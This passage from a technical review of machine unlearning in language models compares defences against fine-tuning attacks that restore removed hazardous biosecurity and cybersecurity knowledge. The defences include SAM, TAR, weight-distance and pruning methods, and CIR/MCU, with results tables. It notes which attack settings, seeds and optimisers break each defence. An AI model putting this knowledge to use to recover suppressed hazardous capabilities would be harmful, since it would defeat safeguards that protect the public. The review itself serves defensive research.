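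NPO caused most of the loss in general ability. It lowered Zephyr-7B's MMLU score by about 14 points, from about 58%, and SAM lowered it by another two. Models with SAM could relearn more slowly just because they are weaker, but the GradDiff results are evidence against this. When added to GradDiff, SAM raised the MMLU score by three points and still lowered the WMDP score after relearning on 20 texts, from 55% to 35%. Even so, the most resistant model in the table had lost about half of its original lead over guessing on MMLU, a loss few developers would accept.

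RMU preserved general ability far better, but SAM did little to increase its resistance. Fan and colleagues point out that RMU changes only three layers, while an attacker can change all of them. They got more resistance by calculating the worst change over the first seven layers instead of only the three that RMU trains. So far, combining the two methods has produced models that are either useful or somewhat resistant, but not both.

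### Choosing ρ, and four other ways to flatten the loss

The radius ρ sets how strong an attacker the developer trains against. Fan and colleagues used 0.01 for their main experiments and tested values ten times smaller and larger on MUSE, a benchmark for making models forget copyrighted text. In the experiment below, they removed the Harry Potter books from a model that had trained on them. One score measures how closely the model reproduces passages word for word, and another how well it answers questions about the books. Both scores were zero after unlearning at every value of ρ they tested.

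| ρ | Retained knowledge | Word-for-word score after relearning | Question score after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary NPO) | 34.7 | 67.5 | 45.3 |
| 0.001 | 37.4 | 70.9 | 42.5 |
| 0.01 | 35.5 | 58.4 | 38.3 |
| 0.1 | 23.9 | 53.0 | 40.5 |

SAM made little difference at a radius (ρ) of 0.001. At 0.1, the model still forgot the books completely but retained less of what it was supposed to keep, so a developer can't just raise ρ until the model resists every attack worth worrying about. Fan and colleagues write that too large a radius stops the model forgetting properly, but their own figures don't show this at 0.1.

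If flatness is what protects the model, other ways of flattening the loss should work too. Fan and colleagues tried four. Randomised smoothing replaces the worst change with random ones, and minimises the average loss over them:

L_RS = E[L_forget(θ + δ)], with each entry of δ drawn from a normal distribution

The gradient penalty uses the approximate form of SAM directly as the loss, L_forget + ρ‖g‖. Curvature regularisation penalises the change in the gradient over a short distance μ in the steepest direction:

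L_CR = L_forget(θ) + γ · ‖∇L_forget(θ + μv) − ∇L_forget(θ)‖

Weight averaging keeps the loss function unchanged and takes the mean of the weights from several points late in training. In these experiments, averaging began at step 100 of 125 and included a new set of weights every five steps.

| Method, added to NPO | MMLU | 20 texts | 40 texts | 60 texts | 20 texts, three passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
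| Nothing | 44% | 43% | 61% | 63% | 63% |
| SAM | 42% | 30% | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| Randomised smoothing | 41% | 35% | 50% | 59% | 58% |
| Gradient penalty | 45% | 39% | 56% | 57% | 57% |
| Curvature regularisation | 43% | 38% | 56% | 57% | 48% |
| Weight averaging | 46% | 31% | 55% | 60% | 57% |

All four made the WMDP score recover more slowly, which supports the idea that flatness matters. Against the smallest attack, weight averaging worked almost as well as SAM, kept a higher MMLU score and needed no extra gradient calculations, but much of its advantage had disappeared when the attack used 60 texts. Randomised smoothing lowers the average curvature over all directions, and a random change to billions of weights rarely points in the direction an attacker would move them. That may be why it did so much worse than SAM over three passes.

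The gradient penalty's result is harder to explain. In theory the penalty approximates SAM, yet after three passes its score was 57%, against 41% for SAM. Either the approximation misses something important, or the results depend considerably on the settings chosen for each method.

### Forgetting books and news articles

The MUSE tests measure the text a model generates, so they avoid one weakness of multiple-choice questions. But they cover material that the models learned through fine-tuning, which Deeb and Roger found easier to erase than facts learned in the original training.

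Relearning still restored most of the removed knowledge. Before unlearning, the model scored 99.6 for reproducing the Harry Potter books and 58.3 for answering questions about them. After ordinary NPO, relearning restored 68% of the reproduction score and 78% of the question-answering score. With SAM at its usual setting, it restored 59% and 66%. Both unlearned models had also lost nearly half of the knowledge they were meant to retain.

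A second test used BBC news articles. The original model's word-for-word score was 58.3, and unlearning reduced it to zero both with and without SAM. Relearning returned it to 56.6 for ordinary NPO and 51.5 with SAM. The score on questions about the articles fell less, from 62.9 to 43.9 with NPO and 42.3 with SAM, then recovered to 57.6 and 54.7 respectively. SAM helped in every comparison, but its advantage was between about 3 and 9 points, much less than in the best WMDP result.

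### What happened over 500 steps

Lee and colleagues tested SAM against much longer attacks. They tried to remove Korean from their English–Korean model, and to remove multiplication and division, but not addition and subtraction, from a 300-million-parameter arithmetic model. They combined SAM with MaxEnt unlearning and tried eight values of ρ, from 0.001 to 0.1. They also tested eight versions of representation noising (RepNoise), which adds noise to the model's internal representations of the forget set.

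Lee and colleagues measured the recovered skill after 40 and 500 relearning steps. In the language experiment, each step used eight passages of up to 2,048 tokens, so the shorter attack used about 650,000 tokens and the longer one about 8 million. Both defences deteriorated markedly under the longer attack and lost much of their advantage over ordinary unlearning. They ended well behind UNDO, the team's own distillation-based method.

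Fan and colleagues also found that SAM's protection shrinks as the attack grows. But the models behind these results were small, and half of the language model's training text was Korean, a far larger share than any hazardous subject would take up in a commercial model's training text. On WMDP, using Google's Gemma-2-2B, SAM and RepNoise offered about the same trade-off between resistance and general ability as UNDO. Lee and colleagues attribute this to giving UNDO too little training. They also found that RepNoise withstood some kinds of attack much better than others, so testing it against only one kind could have overstated its resistance.

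### Why a small radius does not limit a long attack

The distances involved help to explain SAM's decline. If each of n weights changes by s, the total distance is s√n. Zephyr-7B has about 7 billion weights, so a distance of 0.01 spread evenly over them would change each weight by only about 0.00000012.

Fine-tuning can move the weights much further than ρ. Lee and colleagues trained their models with the AdamW optimiser, whose first step changes each weight by roughly the learning rate. Their language model has about 100 million weights, and they attacked it at ten learning rates, from one millionth to one thousandth. At the lowest rate, the first step covers a distance of about 0.01, the usual value of ρ. At the highest, it covers about 10, a thousand times as far. The attack then continues for another 499 steps, though these partly cancel one another out.

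SAM can therefore help against fine-tuning only if the flat region extends well beyond ρ. The results for small attacks suggest that it often does, but the training objective doesn't guarantee it. The forget loss can rise as steeply beyond that region as it would have without SAM.

The attacker can also turn towards whichever direction has become steepest, because fine-tuning recalculates the gradient after every step. SAM guards against only one straight move from the finished weights. Even if the loss kept the same shape everywhere, as in the example with two valleys, flattening it would only delay the attack. Ten equal steps in the flat valley do as much damage as one in the sharp valley, and each step takes little compute.

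A developer could train against a larger radius ρ, but the MUSE results show the drawback of doing so. The straight-line estimate used to compute δ* also becomes less accurate as ρ grows, so the program may no longer find the worst change.

### Later evidence on flatness

SAM has continued to do well against small attacks. *Beyond Superficial Unlearning* (Fang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) used the same min-max objective to stop models that describe images from mentioning objects that are not there. LLaVA-v1.5-7B originally made this mistake in 49.4% of its captions. An earlier unlearning method called EFUF lowered the rate to 41.8%, but relearning on 140 examples brought it back to 48.9%. SAM lowered the rate to 34.4%, and it was only 34.6% after the same attack. SAM held up less well on mPLUG-Owl-7B, where relearning reversed about a quarter of its improvement, compared with 60% of EFUF's.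 These results concern a habit, inventing objects, rather than a body of knowledge, and the 140-example attack is closer in scale to Fan and colleagues' attacks than to Lee and colleagues' longer one.

Cheng and Amiri (2026), in *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, reached flat regions by a different route. Mode connectivity means that a smooth path through the space of possible weights joins two models, and that every model along the path performs about as well as those at the ends. Cheng and Amiri unlearned the same original model twice, giving weights θ₁ and θ₂, and joined them with a curve:

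φ(t) = (1 − t)²θ₁ + 2t(1 − t)θ₁₂ + t²θ₂

They trained the middle point, θ₁₂, so that models along the curve would also do badly on the forget set and well on the retain set. They then averaged the weights of the two end models and three models between them.

On the WMDP cybersecurity questions, the averaged model resisted relearning much better than one unlearned with ordinary NPO. But the attack used generic Wikipedia text, which is a gentler test than fine-tuning on the unlearned subject. The result supports weight averaging as a low-compute way to gain some resistance, but it doesn't show how the averaged model would perform after hundreds of steps of fine-tuning on hacking material.

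Cheng and Amiri's results also suggest that a smooth region can contain models that have forgotten very little, so smoothness should not be treated as a sign of removal. Along one smooth path between models unlearned with RMU, the scores for forgetting and retention barely changed, while a measure of how much a model reveals about its training data swung between its two extremes, −100 and +100. With larger models and larger forget sets, the paths became smoother but the unlearning got worse.

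In ordinary training, one of SAM's main benefits is that it stops a network from memorising noise. Tang and Khanna (2025) studied unlearning in image classifiers in *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning*. They analysed a small network mathematically and found that when it unlearns by gradient ascent, SAM keeps this benefit for the retained data, but on the forget set it behaves much like training without SAM. SAM still improved unlearning in their experiments, partly because it could preserve general accuracy with less weight on the retain loss.

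Tang and Khanna's best method did the opposite of what Fan and colleagues recommend. It splits the network in two and trains one part with SAM on the retained images, while the other part maximises sharpness on the forget set. However, Tang and Khanna wanted to erase the traces of particular images, and they tested, among other things, whether an outsider could tell that those images had been in the training data. This is a test of privacy, and a model could pass it and still relearn quickly. Their result therefore does not contradict the relearning results, but it is a reason not to assume that flatness on the forget set helps with every kind of unlearning.

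Another possibility is that some other property that accompanies flatness explains part of the effect. Grokking is a sudden improvement on new examples long after a model has fitted its training data. Liang and Li (2025), in *Grokked Models Are Better Unlearners*, compared image classifiers before and after grokking. They tried to make one, a ResNet, forget 15% of the images in two classes. Before grokking, one unlearning method lowered its accuracy on those images only from 86.3% to 85.4%. After grokking, the method lowered it from 100% to 79.5%, and the network still classified 81.9% of new images correctly.

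Liang and Li report that SAM provides some of these benefits without grokking, which suggests that flatness contributes. They also credit a change in the gradients. Before grokking, the forget and retain gradients pointed in almost the same direction (cosine similarity 0.999), so any step that damaged performance on one set damaged it on the other. After grokking, the similarity was 0.426. Flatness and separate gradients appeared together in these networks, so the comparison cannot show how much each contributed. It also mainly measures how cleanly a model forgets, not how long it takes to relearn.

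### Flat pretraining and unwanted knowledge

SAM can also protect knowledge that a developer wants to keep. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, applied it to the original training of language models, known as pretraining. Fine-tuning on a new task often damages what a model already knows. If fine-tuning changes the weights by Δ, the resulting rise in the pretraining loss is roughly

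½ · ‖Δ‖² · κ

where κ is the curvature of that loss in the direction of Δ. This is the formula for the two valleys again, except that the valley now holds the model's existing knowledge and the developer wants it to stay there.

In a model with 60 million parameters, fine-tuning on computer code raised the pretraining loss by 0.5 after ordinary training but by only 0.1 after training with SAM, although both versions learned the code equally well. SAM nearly doubles the compute needed for training, so Watts and colleagues also tried using it only near the end. They took a one-billion-parameter model already trained on 4 trillion tokens and trained it on another 50 billion with SAM. Compared with a model given the same extra training without SAM, it lost 31% less of its general ability when fine-tuned on mathematics problems and 35% less when fine-tuned to follow instructions. It did no better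 when fine-tuned on music.

Watts and colleagues acknowledge that low curvature gives no guarantee once the weights move beyond the region where the formula holds. In practice, the formula usually overestimated how much the models would forget, especially when fine-tuning used high learning rates. This is mildly encouraging for SAM as a defence, because it means flatness can still help after fairly large changes. It doesn't establish whether flatness prevents relearning, because an attacker deliberately targets the missing knowledge, whereas ordinary fine-tuning damages old knowledge only by accident.

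The same finding could also mean that flattening the pretraining loss makes it harder to remove knowledge later. That loss covers everything in the training data, including hazardous subjects unless the developer has filtered them out, so flattening it should make the unwanted knowledge more durable along with the rest. Unlearning also changes the weights, and the change may need to be larger to have the same effect. If unlearning only suppresses the knowledge, that knowledge may also be more likely to survive later fine-tuning, including an attacker's.

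This is an inference, and some evidence is against it. Tang and Khanna found that SAM improved the unlearning of image classifiers even when they used it only in the original training. A flatter model can tolerate stronger unlearning before its other abilities suffer, and that may outweigh the added difficulty of removing more durable knowledge. A direct test would take models pretrained with and without SAM, unlearn the same hazardous subject from each until their scores matched, and compare how quickly they relearned it.

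Filtering the data first would avoid the problem of preserving hazardous knowledge, but flat pretraining would not then stop the model from learning the missing subject later, because the loss it flattens contains nothing about that subject. The models trained with SAM learned their new tasks as well as the others did and usually kept more of their old abilities, so an attacker who taught such a model the missing material might end up with a more capable model than if they had started from an ordinary release.

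## Simulated attackers, weight distance and minor components

SAM prepares a model for one small, straight move away from its finished weights, but an attacker takes hundreds of steps and can change direction at each one. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) simulated whole fine-tuning attacks during the developer's training. Their method, tampering attack resistance (TAR), adapts meta-learning, a family of techniques that prepare a model for later training. Researchers usually use meta-learning to find weights from which a model learns new tasks quickly, but TAR uses it to find weights from which a model relearns a forbidden subject slowly.

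### Attacks inside the training loop

TAR begins with a model that the developer has already unlearned in an ordinary way. Tamirisa and colleagues used a method close to RMU. They then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for 750 rounds, each with four steps:

1. The program copies the current weights and fine-tunes the copy for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
2. It tests the attacked copy on hazardous text, using a loss that is lowest when the copy spreads its probabilities evenly over all tokens.
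3. It works out which change to the copy's weights would lower that loss, and makes the change to the original weights.
4. It also trains the original weights to predict ordinary text, and to keep their activations on that text near their starting values.

If A(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated attack on θ, the objective is

min_θ λ · E[L_TR(A(θ))] + L_retain(θ)

where L_TR is the loss from step 2, averaged over different attacks, and λ sets its importance.

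Step 3 takes a shortcut. An exact calculation would trace how every starting weight affects the result of 64 rounds of fine-tuning, which is impractical for a large model. TAR instead assumes that any change to the starting weights passes through the attack intact. To see what this leaves out, imagine that the attacker's loss is a valley with curvature k, and that the attacker descends it with learning rate η. Each step multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηk, so after T steps the fraction of the developer's change that survives is

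(1 − ηk)^T

TAR treats this fraction as 1. This approximation causes little error if ηk is 0.001, because 94% of the change survives 64 steps, but only 4% survives if ηk is 0.05. The approximation is therefore worst in the directions where an attacker can undo the developer's work fastest.

The choice of L_TR also mattered. An earlier method maximized the attacker's prediction loss. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the model learned to make the loss rise sharply in the first few steps of an attack, but the attacker then recovered. When they trained for evenly spread probabilities instead, the model eventually resisted the attack for all 64 steps.

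The table gives their results. The general score is MMLU without the subjects closest to the hazardous one.

| WMDP subject | Original model | TAR before attack | TAR after attack (average) | RMU after attack (average) | General score, original and TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 64.9% | 67.3%, 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 46.0% | 68.2%, 56.5% |
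| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 42.2% | 68.2%, 60.7% |

This is much better than RMU, but it lowered general ability by an average of 10.6 points. The biosecurity model lost about 30% of its above-chance accuracy on subjects unrelated to biosecurity.

Tamirisa and colleagues ran 26 fine-tuning attacks on the biosecurity model and 24 on each of the others, most lasting 500 steps. They varied the data, optimiser, batch size and learning rate. TAR was less robust to some learning rates not used in its training, and to parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains only a small set of added weights. An average can hide such failures. If 23 attacks left the biosecurity score at 30% and three restored it completely, the average would be about 35%, close to the reported figure. An attacker needs only one successful attack. Tamirisa and colleagues considered only fine-tuning, so their results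 don't cover pruning, merging or distillation.

### Reruns with small changes

An earlier version of the TAR paper claimed resistance to up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, using the biosecurity models that Tamirisa and colleagues had released. They repeated three of the original 1,000-step attacks with the original code, running each five times with a different random seed, which fixes chance details of training such as the order of the examples. Changing the seed was enough to make the defence fail.

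Qi and colleagues tested RepNoise in the same way, and it failed too. Across the two defences, results changed sharply when the researchers used a different implementation of the same attack, slightly altered the fine-tuning settings, or slightly changed the format of the test questions.

An attacker can make several attempts and needs only one to succeed. If each run has a 30% probability of breaking a defence, five independent runs have an 83% probability of breaking it at least once. Developers should therefore report the worst result for the defence across several runs.

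Qi and colleagues accept that TAR may still make attacks harder in some cases, but they recommend that claims about defences be as narrow as the ratings for burglar-proof safes. A TL-15 rating certifies only that a safe will withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes.

In *TamperTest*, Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026) fine-tuned 11 models for 500 steps and tested them every 100. They calculated a score at each test by multiplying the model's error rate on WMDP biosecurity questions by its average accuracy on three general tests, then averaged the scores over the attack. The TAR model scored lowest, at about 0.15, while Llama 3.1 8B with no added defence scored 0.316.

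The TAR model's average error rate on biosecurity was about 92%, and its general accuracy was about 14%. Random guessing would have produced roughly 75% and 25%, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers to most questions of any kind. The attack did not recover the hazardous knowledge, as a defender would want, but it may only have been a bad attack for this model. Dahlgren and Muhamed used one learning rate in their main comparison, and a gentler attack might have left the model able to answer. They also used only 100 questions per test.

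In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) searched for effective attack settings as part of the test. They ran nine kinds of attack on 21 open-weight models and tried 40 combinations of settings for each attack on each model, or 360 per model. From these they kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by no more than 10%. Every model failed against at least one attack, including a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct protected by TAR. All 21 ended above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1 for compliance with harmful requests.

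The TamperBench result supports Qi and colleagues' warning about defences tested at only a few settings. But it does not show that anyone recovered the biosecurity knowledge that TAR had suppressed, because TamperBench measures how readily a model complies, and a model can comply and still answer incorrectly.

### Moving the weights further away

Another way to delay an attacker is to leave the unlearned weights far from the original ones, so that fine-tuning has to move them further. The idea came from a 2025 study of image classifiers, *From Dormant to Deleted*, by Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues. They chose networks small enough to retrain from scratch, so they could compare every unlearned model with a retrained one.

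They trained the networks on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs in ten classes, and then tried to make them forget 500 unusual pictures of aeroplanes. Typical pictures would have been useless, because a network can usually classify a typical aeroplane photograph correctly without having been trained on it. After unlearning, accuracy on the forgotten pictures was around 50%, about the same as the oracle's.

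Siddiqui and colleagues then fine-tuned the networks on the retained pictures alone. With many of the unlearning methods, accuracy on the forgotten aeroplanes rose to nearly 100%, but the oracle stayed at 50% after the same fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on the retained pictures evidently did not teach a network to classify the forgotten ones, so the information must have stayed in the unlearned networks' weights. This is cleaner evidence than Łucki and colleagues could get from ten harmless texts, because they had no oracle for Zephyr-7B.

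Two properties of the weights predicted which networks would resist. One was the distance between the original weights θ₀ and the unlearned weights θ_u:

d = ‖θ_u − θ₀‖

The other was whether the loss rises along the straight line between the original and unlearned weights. If it doesn't, fine-tuning can move the weights back toward the original without passing through higher loss. Siddiqui and colleagues designed methods whose training objectives push the weights away from the original, and these resisted relearning much better than methods that act only on a network's outputs or activations. They also added TAR as a second stage after three different unlearning methods. TAR gave no extra resistance, but Tamirisa and colleagues had designed it for language models, and it may work poorly on small image networks.

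The main attacks used the retained pictures with 0, 10 or 100 of the forgotten ones mixed in. Siddiqui and colleagues chose this setting for its clarity. It remains open whether weight distance helps when the target is a whole subject in a language model, with no fixed list of examples to forget.

### Distance without forgetting

Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (August 2026) showed in *Distance Is Not Enough* how weight distance can mislead. They added random noise to the weights of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which moved them 404 units from the original, compared with 443 for their own unlearning method. The noise lowered the model's WMDP cybersecurity score only slightly, from 58.3% to 56.2%, and fine-tuning on retained data then lowered it to 53.5%. The noisy model had forgotten almost nothing, so the fine-tuning attack had little to recover. But it looked robust by both measures, because its weights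 had moved far and its score did not rise under attack.

Chen and colleagues argue that a change lasts only if it falls on weights that matter for the forget set and not for the retain set. Their measure, the forget-retain alignment gap (FRAG), compares where the change fell with where it should have fallen. W_ij is the original weight connecting input j of a layer to output i, and x_j is the typical size of input j, measured separately on forget texts and retain texts. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the definition is

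F_ij = |W_ij| · x_j(forget) / x_j(retain)

R_ij = |W_ij| · x_j(retain) / x_j(forget)

D_ij = (change in W_ij)²

FRAG = cos(F, D) − cos(R, D)

Here cos is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional and 0 when they do not overlap. F is large for weights that matter mostly to the forget set, and R for those that matter mostly to the retain set.

Suppose a layer has two weights, both of size 1. The first has an input of 4 on forget texts and 1 on retain texts, and the second has the reverse. Then F is (4, 0.25) and R is (0.25, 4).

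| Change to the two weights | Distance moved | cos(F, D) | cos(R, D) | FRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.998 | 0.062 | 0.94 |
| (10, 10) | 14.1 | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0 |
| (0, 10) | 10 | 0.062 | 0.998 | −0.94 |

The smallest change has the best score because all of it falls on the right weight. Scores in real models are far lower. The noisy Qwen model scored 0.004, and the best score on that model was 0.092.

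This should matter because the gradient for W_ij contains x_j as a factor. If an input is close to zero on the attacker's texts, fine-tuning hardly moves the weights attached to it, so a change made to those weights survives. As Chen and colleagues acknowledge, the argument weakens once the attacker has texts on the forgotten subject, because those texts activate the same inputs again.

They tested FRAG on 30 unlearned versions of two small Llama models that had learned about TOFU's invented authors, attacking each version with both forget and retain data. FRAG's rank correlation with the amount recovered was −0.78, where −1 would be perfect prediction, compared with −0.36 for weight distance. When they left out models made with their own method, the correlations were −0.74 for FRAG and −0.10 for weight distance.

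These correlations probably overstate how useful FRAG is to a developer. Methods that delete selected weights score hundreds of times higher than methods that change every weight slightly, and Chen and colleagues say that FRAG ranks the second group only coarsely. Much of the correlation may therefore come from the difference between these two groups. The formula is also sensitive to how it measures a weight's importance. On 15 of the models, replacing the input sizes with squared gradients, another common choice, changed the correlation from −0.92 to +0.57.

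One of Chen and colleagues' results supports weight distance instead. GradDiff moved the Qwen model's weights 507 units, further than any other method, and had a FRAG score of almost zero. It lowered the cybersecurity score to 24.5%, and fine-tuning on retained data raised that score only to 27.5%. Chen and colleagues class this model as degenerate and leave it out of their ranking, yet its MMLU score after unlearning was 72.6%, higher than the 66.8% for the method they recommend.

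That method, forget-retain pruning (FRP), zeroes the 3% of weights in certain layers that matter most to the forget set and least to the retain set. On the same Qwen model, it lowered the cybersecurity score from 58.3% to 42.9%, and the score was 41.7% after fine-tuning on retained data. RMU's score rose from 47.9% to 55.2% after the same fine-tuning. FRP's removal survived, but it had eliminated less than half of the model's lead over guessing and lowered its MMLU score by 12 points.

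FRP also failed under longer attacks. On TOFU, Chen and colleagues measured extraction strength, a score from 0 to 1 for how easily a model completes a forgotten text word for word. The attack trained the model on forget and retain data together.

| Passes through the attack data | Oracle | FRP | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.060 | 0.062 | 0.085 | 0.035 |
| 1 | 0.068 | 0.120 | 0.137 | 0.461 |
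| 5 | 0.126 | 0.318 | 0.404 | 0.936 |
| 10 | 0.365 | 0.752 | 0.820 | 0.999 |

The oracle's score rises because the attack teaches it the texts for the first time. FRP's score rises about twice as much, so FRP still holds information that the oracle never had.

Chen and colleagues also varied the attacker's optimiser. Of the five they tried, two recovered almost nothing from any model and a third ruined every model, so a developer who tested with only one of these three could have concluded that every method in the table was secure. On WMDP, they report only a single pass of fine-tuning on retained data, so they have not tested FRP against an attacker who trains on hacking texts.

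### Dominant and minor components

Xiao, Xu and colleagues, whose retest of RMU appeared in May 2026, asked where unlearning acts within a model's activations. Each activation in Llama-3.1-8B is a list of 4,096 numbers that do not vary independently. Principal component analysis finds the direction in which activations vary most across a set of texts, then the perpendicular direction that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. Xiao and colleagues found that a few dominant components account for nearly all the variation on the forget set, and many minor ones account for the rest.

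They measured how far an attack reversed the effect of unlearning along each component v_k:

Recovery_k = [(h_u − h_r) · v_k] / [(h_u − h₀) · v_k]

Here h₀, h_u and h_r are the activations of the original, unlearned and relearned models. If unlearning moves an activation from 10 to 2 along some component and relearning brings it back to 9, the recovery is 7/8, or 88%. Unlearning mostly changed activations along the dominant components, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of that change. Changes along minor components were small, but relearning reversed less of them. The pattern was the same for gradient ascent, NPO and RMU.

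Xiao and colleagues explain this with an approximation that holds for small changes to the weights:

Recovery_k ≈ 1 − exp(−c · σ_k² · T)

T is the number of attack steps, σ_k² is the variance along component k, and c is a constant. The decay has the same form as in the TAR example, with variance in place of curvature. If one component has a hundredth of another's variance, an attack that reverses 90% of the change along the higher-variance component reverses only about 2% of the change along the lower-variance one.

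On this formula alone, an attacker could recover everything with 100 times as many steps, which Casper and colleagues' cost estimates suggest would be affordable. Xiao and colleagues also argue that dominant components carry features that many texts share, such as topic and grammar, so training on one set of facts repairs these components for all the others. Minor components, in their account, carry details of individual facts, and gradients from unrelated facts cancel out in them. If this is right, no amount of training on other facts would bring back a missing one.

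Their method, minor component unlearning (MCU), removes the dominant part of each activation before calculating the forget loss:

P(h) = h − Σ (h · v_k) v_k

The sum covers the average direction of the activations and the largest few components, 8 directions in all for biosecurity and 32 for cybersecurity. The forget loss then depends only on the remaining minor components, so training has to act on those.

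### Filtering the update instead

Eight months earlier, Sondej and Yang (2025) started from a similar diagnosis in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*. They calculated the weight change that would make a small Llama model forget that Paris is the capital of France. The same change had 84% as strong an effect on the fact that Madrid is the capital of Spain. An attacker who trains on other capitals would repair the shared damage and recover Paris too.

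The overlap comes from the way training changes a layer. If a is the activation entering the layer and g is the gradient at its output, the change to the weights is

ΔW = −η · g · aᵀ

On a different text with activation a′, this changes the layer's output by −η · g · (a · a′). Suppose the two facts have activations (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1), where the first number is what they share. Then a · a is 101 and a · a′ is 100, so unlearning the first fact changes the output on the second 99% as much as on the first. If the program first removes the shared part of a, leaving (0, 1, 0), the effect on the second fact is zero. The effect on the first also falls from 101 to 1, so training needs larger steps or more of them.

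CIR does this by removing the average and the 24 largest principal components from the activations, and the average and the 36 largest from the gradients. Sondej and Yang combined it with a forget loss called MLP breaking, which makes the output of the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers on forget texts stop resembling the original output. Language models seem to store most of their facts in these layers. MCU changes what the loss measures, while CIR filters the resulting update, so a developer can use both.

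Sondej and Yang also offer an explanation for Deeb and Roger's results. In 50 unlearning runs, what a model forgot before its loss on retained text had risen by 0.1% stayed forgotten after an attack, but most of what it forgot after that point came back. Deeb and Roger had allowed damage of up to 5%. Sondej and Yang found the 0.1% threshold by trial and error, so other models may need a different one. Stopping early also doesn't make the older methods effective, because none of those they tested had lowered the WMDP score by more than one point at that threshold.

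### How CIR and MCU compare

Xiao and colleagues tested both methods on Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 65.1% on MMLU, 57.6% on the cybersecurity questions and 64.0% on the biosecurity questions before unlearning. They used the held-out-facts test, with 100 passes of fine-tuning. Each row describes two models, one unlearned for cybersecurity and one for biosecurity.

| Method | Cyber: MMLU | Cyber: before attack | Cyber: after attack | Bio: MMLU | Bio: before attack | Bio: after attack |
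|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP breaking | 61.8% | 27.3% | 55.8% | 58.7% | 29.9% | 58.8% |
| + MCU | 60.4% | 26.0% | 52.0% | 60.3% | 29.1% | 57.5% |
| + CIR | 65.0% | 20.2% | 37.2% | 64.8% | 22.1% | 29.7% |
| + CIR + SAM | 65.3% | 26.2% | 28.5% | 64.9% | 25.9% | 31.4% |
| + CIR + MCU | 64.7% | 25.9% | 31.6% | 64.5% | 22.8% | 26.4% |

When CIR and MCU were used together, the attack reversed only 18% of the drop in the cybersecurity score and 9% of the drop in the biosecurity score, and the unlearning lowered MMLU by less than a point. In the same test, the attack reversed 90% and 62% of RMU's effect, and RMU reduced general ability far more. No other unlearning method covered so far has been this resistant while doing so little damage to general ability.

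CIR accounts for most of the improvement. MCU alone lowered the cybersecurity score after an attack by about 4 points, while CIR alone lowered it by nearly 19. This weakens the claim that unlearning lasts because the loss targets minor components, but a control experiment supports the claim. When Xiao and colleagues started from CIR and removed the same number of middle-ranking or random components instead of the dominant ones, the score after an attack stayed at about 37%.

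SAM worked better combined with CIR than alone. CIR with SAM scored 28.5% on cybersecurity, better than the 31.6% for CIR with MCU, but it did worse on biosecurity. Xiao and colleagues call SAM's benefits limited and inconsistent, but neither combination is clearly ahead on these figures.

The held-out sets had only about 41 questions for cybersecurity and 29 for biosecurity, so the 3-point advantage from adding MCU to CIR on biosecurity amounts to one question. The overall pattern is less likely to be luck, because MCU also lowered post-attack scores by 5 to 9 points in all four WMDP comparisons on Gemma2-9B and Qwen3-8B.

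Sondej and Yang's own figures sound more dramatic because they are ratios. They report that CIR lowered post-attack accuracy 80 times as much as the best older method on biosecurity, and 30 times as much on cybersecurity. A model that starts at 64% can fall only about 39 points before it reaches chance, so a ratio of 80 means that the older method lowered accuracy by half a point or less.

A more serious limitation is that the forget set contained every fact in the final test. Sondej and Yang wrote it directly from the WMDP questions, with three short sentences for each fact, and Xiao and colleagues used the same sentences. Li and colleagues had ruled out such overlap for RMU. The results show that CIR can make facts in the forget set hard to recover, but not whether it does the same for related facts outside the set.

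A longer list of facts would need little compute. CIR took less than three seconds of processor time per fact, so a million facts would take under 850 hours on a single processor if the time grew in proportion. Writing the list would be harder. Sondej and Yang estimate that covering biology and cybersecurity properly would take orders of magnitude more facts than WMDP contains, and specialists would have to write them. Publishing the list would also be a security risk.

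The attacks were also narrow, using a few hundred short sentences repeated many times, whereas O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on about 305 million tokens. Xiao and colleagues added an attack that pulls the model's activations back towards those of the original. It recovered slightly more than ordinary fine-tuning did on biosecurity and slightly less on cybersecurity, but it requires the original model, and anyone who has that doesn't need to attack the unlearned one. Xiao and colleagues did not test quantisation, a common way of storing weights at lower precision, which can accidentally revive unlearned knowledge.

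Unlearning in one language may also carry over only partly to others. In Sondej and Yang's example, unlearning the English sentence about Paris affected the German version about half as strongly as the English one, the Russian version 16% as strongly and the Portuguese version only 4%. They conclude that a developer would have to repeat the unlearning in other languages.

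## Distilling an unlearned model into a new network

CIR and the other methods covered so far all edit the weights that learned the capability. Lee and colleagues also begin by unlearning the capability in an ordinary way, but they then use the unlearned model as the teacher for a new network with random weights. They discard the old weights because, in an experiment, unlearning failed even with a perfect target.

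### Matching an oracle

An unlearning loss that scores outputs can only approximate how a model would behave if it had never been trained on the unwanted material. Lee and colleagues could train a model directly on that behaviour because they had an oracle trained only on English text. The oracle was trained on about 1 billion tokens, and their 100-million-parameter reference model on about 2 billion, half English and half Korean.

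They then trained two students to copy the oracle, using the KL divergence as the loss. One student began as the reference model, which knew Korean, and the other began with random weights. The training text was again half Korean. The oracle predicts Korean text like a model that has never seen the language, so the first student learned to match those predictions token by token. By the end, both students' KL divergence from the oracle was close to zero.

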